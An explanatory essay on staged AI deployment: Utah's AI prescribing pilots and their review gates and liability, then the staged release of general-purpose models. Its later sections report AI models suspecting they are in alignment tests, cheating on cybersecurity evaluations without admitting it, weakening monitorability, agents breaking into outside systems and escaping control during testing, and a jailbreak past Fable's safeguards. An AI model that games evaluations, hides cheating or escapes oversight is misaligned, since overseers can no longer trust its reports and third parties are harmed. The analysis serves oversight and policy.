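In Utah, AI systems can now prescribe some medicines, and physicians check less of their work as experience with them grows. Doctronic, a New York company, runs the state's first pilot, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using software to issue new prescriptions for acne.

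Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing can together agree not to enforce such rules against a named company for up to 12 months. The office can then grant up to two one-year extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Renewing prescriptions with Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the first pilot. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines,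 it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

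The original gate was weak because 250 patients spread over nearly 200 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. The list ran from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding, and a good record with vitamins is poor evidence about blood thinners. The office later required 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group advances, much as the FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine separately for ETOPS. The office also removed two drugs: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

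Doctronic's agreement also lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. The state did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

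About three months after Doctronic's launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, reports no serious safety incidents by then. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in cases where physicians and the AI had disagreed. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients. The first term ran until October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the office decided to extend it.

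### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's software has a harder task than Doctronic's because no physician has already diagnosed the patient. It scores the acne from photographs of the face at five angles and chooses a treatment using the patient's medical history as well.

The state has compensated by setting much narrower limits on what the software can do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from only eight medicines, all creams, gels or similar skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment.

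| Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Afterwards, each week |
| After the first 500 | At least 10% of prescriptions | Afterwards, each month |

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, Nolla needs the office's approval to move to the next stage after the 100th patient. Physicians must also have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the software must have missed no "hard stops", the cases it has to hand to a physician. If Nolla misses a target, it stays at the current stage.

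If there is a severe reaction, a data breach or a critical software failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, pause automatic prescribing and return to physician review of every case. The office can also end the pilot at any time, for any reason. Either response is easier than withdrawing an approved product, because Nolla has no right to continue.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%, assuming Nolla has not changed the software in the meantime.

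That is enough evidence for the most likely harms. Acne creams commonly cause redness, dryness or peeling. Patients notice these effects, which usually fade once they stop the treatment. Nolla also asks patients to check in every week. If 3% of patients got a needlessly harsh cream, most would be uncomfortable for a few days, and the company would soon know.

The count is not enough to rule out rare, severe harms. If a treatment caused a life-threatening allergic reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no case among the first 500. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a reaction. The count also gives little protection against hidden errors, such as mistaking an early skin cancer for a spot, because a physician looking at the same photographs could make the same mistake.

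The requirement to miss no hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because only patients who should be stopped can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients were pregnant or had another reason for refusal, and the software caught all ten, it could still miss about one such patient in four in the long run. Nolla can test this more thoroughly with past or invented cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. But such tests can't show how often a real patient will misunderstand a question or not know that she is pregnant.

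The 95% agreement target is also lenient. A system that physicians would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a one in 17 chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a reviewer who sees the AI's choice first may approve it out of habit, particularly after dozens of sensible ones. Nolla's use of two independent physicians helps with this, and occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong prescription would test whether the reviewers were still paying attention.

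Once physicians review only a tenth of prescriptions, each error has a one in ten chance of being in the sample. About 29 errors would have to occur before the reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At this stage, the pilot relies mostly on patients to notice and report problems, which is reasonable for problems they can easily notice, such as a rash.

The same method is much less reassuring for Doctronic. After 250 renewals of blood thinners without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1.2%, and a bad renewal could lead to a stroke or a fatal bleed. Even after 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the rate could still be 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. Physicians make mistakes with renewals too, so the AI might still be safer than they are. But these gates measure whether physicians agree with the AI's decisions, not whether it causes less harm than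 they do.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Responsibility falls first on the company, Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes it fully responsible for running and monitoring its system. Nolla's terms of service can't disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and the company had to show those terms to the office before launch. Patients can still sue for malpractice.

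The state requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or to insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a young company could run out of money before paying a large claim.

The physician's position is more awkward. Every prescription carries a human prescriber's name and licence, even at the later stages, when that person may never have seen the case. In its public answers, the office describes the professional standards for these clinicians as "untouched". Yet Doctronic's agreement suspends enforcement of several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who is only the named prescriber and does not deal with the patient. That physician is largely safe from the licensing authorities but could still face a malpractice suit.

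A court would then have to decide what a careful physician should have done about a prescription that nobody expected them to read. The physician could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones, although they chose to lend their name and are presumably paid for it. A fair arrangement would extend the company's insurance to the named physician for any case they had no opportunity to review.

Utah has waived a protection for patients without agreeing to pay if the waiver proves to be a mistake. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work, and the agreements state that the pilots are not an endorsement. This keeps taxpayers from insuring a private business. But officials chose which rules to suspend and what evidence would allow less physician review, so they share responsibility for those decisions even if they never owe a patient money.

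### An eye test whose maker accepted liability

The maker of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, avoided much of this confusion. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software, now called LumineticsCore, to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's output and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses.

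Under this division, each party is responsible for what it controls. The test is meant to bring eye screening to clinics without an eye specialist, so a family doctor who uses it can't check its answer. The doctor still has to use it on suitable patients and refer those with a positive result. The company's promise covers only the software's output when clinics use it as intended, so a clinic that ignored a positive result could not blame the company.

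The company could make that promise partly because it knew how often the software was wrong, and an insurer can price a known error rate more easily than an unknown one. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

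Utah's pilots instead collect much of this evidence after launch. Nolla's duty not to disclaim liability comes close to the eye-test company's promise, but each prescription carries a physician's name, so an injured patient could also bring a claim against the physician. The federal regulator has so far stayed out of the dispute. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that the regulator declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot because it considered the matter outside its remit.

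### Physicians' objections and the case for access

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April 2026. The board argued that a refill is a medical decision, because the physician has to look for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the treatment no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

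The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to ask about the same matters the board had listed. The physician review was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but that reason will no longer apply when the review loosens.

The board nevertheless gained some influence. It now has a working group that comments on proposals, and Nolla met the board before its own pilot won approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

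The AMA objects more broadly to AI practising medicine alone. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said such systems should have to meet the same high standards as humans and that he did not think they could. The association also worries that an AI deciding on refills lacks the full clinical context.

Supporters reply that many patients can't easily see a physician. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the board may be comparing the AI with a careful assessment that many patients never get. Dan Liljenquist, an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

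The access argument is strongest for routine renewals, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills may be harmed while waiting for an appointment. Acne is less urgent, but the treatment is also less dangerous, and patients could save a lot of money. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app and about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Fadul also argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma.

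Neither pilot can save physicians much time while they review every prescription, and Nolla's first stage uses two physicians for each prescription. Most of the promised benefits come after review loosens. This gives companies a reason to hurry through the early stages, and the state can't measure most of the benefits before deciding whether to loosen review.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Physicians can serve as a safeguard only while they remain good at the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancer. The clinics had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did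 some examinations without it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

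The difference is worrying, but the study was observational and can't show that the AI caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. The heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer growths. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less watchful when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse but no less harmful to patients.

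Airline pilots must now practise flying by hand for rare emergencies, but Doctronic's agreement does not require the reviewing physicians to practise or be tested without the AI. Feedback is also slower in medicine than in aviation, because a missed growth may not become a cancer for years.

A loss of skill could make Utah's gates easier to pass. The gates are based on how often physicians agree with the AI, and physicians who become worse at spotting its mistakes will agree with it more often. To detect this, the state could have some physicians assess a sample of patients without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the physicians' decisions and the AI's with those of an independent specialist.

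## General-purpose AI models: staged release and the duties of developers and deployers

Utah could limit Nolla's software to eight skin treatments because its purpose was clear. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a prescription, write a poem or look for security flaws in a bank's software. Its developer can't list in advance everything people will ask it to do. The leading developers still release their most powerful models in stages, but they mostly set the conditions for moving from one stage to the next themselves. The stages usually limit who may use a model and for which subjects.

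### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early example of staged release. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it released four versions over nine months. These had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them tend to write more coherently.

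*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff monitored online forums during those months and found some people discussing misuse. Few had the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Four outside research groups also studied the model. OpenAI concluded that the largest version was safe enough to publish, but conceded that monitoring public forums could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

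Another weakness in the evidence was that OpenAI used its experience with smaller versions to judge larger ones. This is reasonable if abilities grow smoothly with size, but a new ability might appear only in the largest version.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staging divided researchers. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of keeping other scientists from checking its work. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that they could build one. OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer stop a determined group, so its later stages mainly delayed such a group.

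Another objection is that a company which chooses its own outside testers can drop them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

### Mythos: from fifty organisations to the public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a release with much higher stakes in 2026. Its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used the model internally and gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and early access gave defenders time to repair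 them before attackers had a comparable tool. Unlike Uber's tests, which did not benefit pedestrians in Tempe, this stage protected some of the people most exposed to the danger.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Stated condition for wider use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing partners, for defensive security | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse, tried first on a weaker model |
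| 9 June, as Fable 5 | The public, with many risky subjects blocked | Better safeguards with fewer false alarms before the blocks narrow |
| 9 June, as Mythos 5 | Existing partners, with cybersecurity blocks lifted | Consultation with the US government and a system for vetting applicants |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify, in three tiers of access | Verification for the tier requested |

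Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI programs called classifiers look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model.

Anthropic published some of the evidence behind the June release. Outside testers in a bug-hunting programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. If each hour counts as a separate trial, the rule of three puts the success rate below about one in 333 hours. At that limit, members of the public with similar skill could still find about 30 in 10,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and costly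 enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In 1988, an airline needed a year's experience and the FAA's approval to move from a 120-minute to a 180-minute ETOPS limit. Anthropic, by contrast, set its own release criteria, arranged most of the tests and decided that the criteria had been met. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute tests models before release but cannot approve or ban them.

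On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

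Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found they could produce the same demonstration. If so, the flaw in the safeguards was real but gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, whereas airlines know what rate of engine shutdowns will prompt the FAA to intervene. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack.

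### Limits without places or weather

California can exclude freeways from a robotaxi permit without considering who uses them, but for many requests to a general-purpose AI model, the right limit depends on who is asking. A request to find a flaw in a program, for example, is useful when the program's owner makes it but dangerous when a thief does. Fable's classifiers set only a rough operating envelope, based on subject, so Anthropic also vets users. As of November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2* was available only to approved organisations, while the public used Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

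Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including those from people developing medicines. Vetting favours organisations that can prove who they are, so an independent researcher may wait longer than a large bank.

Experience with one use says little about another. A million harmless requests for poems are no evidence about medical advice.

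### Shared faults and published weights

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works for one user will probably work for millions until the developer blocks it. Adding more copies as a check helps little, just as having several speed probes didn't help Air France 447 when ice blocked them at about the same time.

Because the copies share one model, they are also easier to repair than a fleet of aircraft, whose engines can't all be replaced overnight. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix every copy at once, or switch them all off, as Anthropic did in June.

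This advantage disappears when the developer publishes a model's *weights*, the trained parameters that let other people run the model on their own machines. It also disappears when weights leak, because the developer can only ask people to delete their copies. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

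Publishing a model's weights lets outside scientists examine it and lets speakers of languages with little written text adapt it for their own use. But publication cannot be undone, so the requirements for release should be stricter than for a hosted service. The tests should also cover what the model can do after a user has removed its safeguards, since the developer can no longer maintain them.

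### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a jet engine on a test stand, a language model can detect signs that its task is artificial, and may behave differently as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases in its testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

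The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected someone was checking. But if that suspicion does affect behaviour, a set of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations where the model thinks someone may be checking. More tests of the same kind would not remove this problem.

Developers also use programs to monitor a model's actions and written reasoning, and to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

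Cheating can also make a model look more capable in tests than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating on cybersecurity tests had tried it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects a test. Early use by real users is therefore more useful than the same number of artificial tests, provided that the developer monitors it. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days by default, partly so that it can look for misuse spread across many requests.

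### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As in Tempe, the test endangered people who had never agreed to take part. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Uber had similarly failed to watch its recordings of safety drivers.

Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident and paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, treating testing as a stage with its own hazards. By 1 October it could resume most of its work with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

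California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety, in breach of California's unfair competition law, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

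That reply is a weak defence even if it is true. Uber could have pointed out in 2018 that other companies also tested with one safety driver. OpenAI's stronger point is that it has published technical findings and tightened its safeguards. A court might reasonably want to avoid punishing a company for disclosing its failures.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits gained through misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the order and the profits probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on the claims. There was no safety driver for prosecutors to charge, so the case will concern the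 company's own decisions.

In December 2026 or January 2027, the European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over escapes by AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 4 December, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research before a product goes on sale. The Commission could answer that assessing the risks of a powerful model includes assessing what it might do during research. If everything before release were exempt, the Act would not cover the stage at which the escapes happened.

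### Providers and deployers in Europe

The AI Act divides duties mainly between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. These roles correspond roughly to the designer and the operating organisation in aviation, but unlike the FAA's ETOPS rules, the Act does not require a separate licence for each.

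Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties because these models pose *systemic risk*, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and AI acting outside human control. Article 55 also requires them to document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

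A deployer's duties depend on what it uses the system for. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who can borrow money, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Many of these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. Providers of high-risk systems must also help human supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. This requirement addresses the problem Bainbridge described, but awareness alone doesn't eliminate it.

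The US order of June 2026, by contrast, was a single instruction to one developer, Anthropic, and it restricted people by nationality, whatever they used the model for. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls. A European hospital that relied on Fable would have lost access overnight and could not have regained it by fulfilling any duty. The order was much faster than a European investigation, which is valuable in an emergency, but it gave companies little idea of what would trigger another order. Anthropic has asked for a lasting and transparent process, with the same rules for all leading developers.

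### A hospital leaves out a blood thinner

Suppose a hospital in Spain adapts a general-purpose model, using its own records, to draft medication lists for patients going home. One draft leaves out a blood thinner. A doctor signs it, and the patient has a stroke.

The hospital is both the provider and the deployer of the medication tool, because it built a new system and put it into service under its own name. If the law classes the tool as a high-risk medical device, the hospital will owe a provider's full duties, though those rules start in August 2027 at the earliest. The hospital is not the provider of the underlying model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, it would normally become one only if adapting the model took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which no hospital could afford.

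To find out who caused the omission, investigators could run the same patient's records through the original model. If the original also leaves out the blood thinner, the developer may have sold a model with a fault that affects every hospital using it. Investigators would then ask whether the developer knew about the fault and had warned its customers. If only the adapted version omits the drug, the hospital's changes are the more likely cause. Because these models can give different answers to the same question, investigators would need to repeat the test many times. They would also need the exact version the hospital started from, which the developer may since have replaced. A hospital that adapts a model should therefore require the developer by contract to keep old versions.

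As the supervising human, the doctor will be the easiest person to blame. If the patient's file had a prominent note about the drug and the doctor didn't look, some of that blame is fair. But if the hospital expected the doctor to approve 60 drafts in a shift, and the previous thousand had been correct, it had designed a moral crumple zone, in which the doctor takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

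The AI Act can lead to fines, but it gives the patient no right to compensation, so the patient would have to sue under other law. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. The patient would have to show that the tool was defective and caused the stroke. The patient could then claim against the hospital as the tool's maker, and also against the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The directive covers injury, death and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so a bank customer who lost money because an adapted model wrongly refused a loan would have to use other laws.

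### Why aviation adopted AI slowly

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt, then a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, drew on interviews with experts across the aviation industry to examine whether competition had led companies to cut corners on AI. According to the university's announcement, copied on Longterm Wiki, he found limited evidence of a "race to the bottom" and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes the report as a case study in adopting AI safety standards through a measured approach that starts with less critical uses.

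Certification probably explains much of that slowness. A designer has to show that a dangerous failure is extremely improbable, which is very hard to do by examining a large neural network. A manufacturer that skipped this step couldn't sell its aircraft, so its rivals had little reason to lower their own standards. EASA did not propose its first AI standards until five years after Hunt's report.

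General-purpose models reached the public without a comparable gatekeeper, which weakens the analogy. If one developer waits, another may release a similar model, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-2. Hunt's finding is therefore a better guide to how AI companies might behave if none could sell a model without outside approval than to how they behave now.

Safety is also harder to define for general-purpose models than for aircraft. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher who worked on a system that prevents mid-air collisions, told Stanford HAI that the definition of safety depends on the application, and that aviation defines it physically. Aviation regulators can count engine shutdowns and collisions, but no single rate covers the harms from a general-purpose model, which might include bad medical advice, a stolen database or a convincing lie.

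Attackers make past experience less useful as well. Unlike natural hazards such as ice in a speed probe, people search for gaps in a model's safeguards and share what they find. The models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, while the 250,000 engine-hours behind an ETOPS approval all came from one combination of aircraft and engine.

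*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from these differences. It argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vague terms of their own, and that this is producing a race to the bottom in military AI. It concludes that general-purpose models should meet the same standards as other safety-critical systems. That conclusion is persuasive once a model has a specific dangerous use. A tool that drafts medication lists has a definite purpose, known users and errors that a hospital can count, so a regulator could set a gate for it much as the FAA does for automatic landing. It is much less clear what a regulator would measure in the underlying model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

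### Reporting AI incidents

Aviation regulators require crews and manufacturers to report dangerous events, although reports made before the Air France 447 crash did not lead to action in time. Comparable duties for AI are newer and narrower. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

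Much of what the public knows about the incidents of summer 2026 came from voluntary disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute. These are useful, but the companies decide how much to include. California says OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control was higher than anything the company had disclosed publicly, and accuses it of stonewalling the state's investigation. Pennsylvania is one of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

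The Indian Express reports that Anthropic identified its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Air France searched its flight recordings in the same way, but only after the crash. Requiring developers to search their logs regularly could uncover such incidents earlier, and would rely less on a company's willingness to volunteer bad news.
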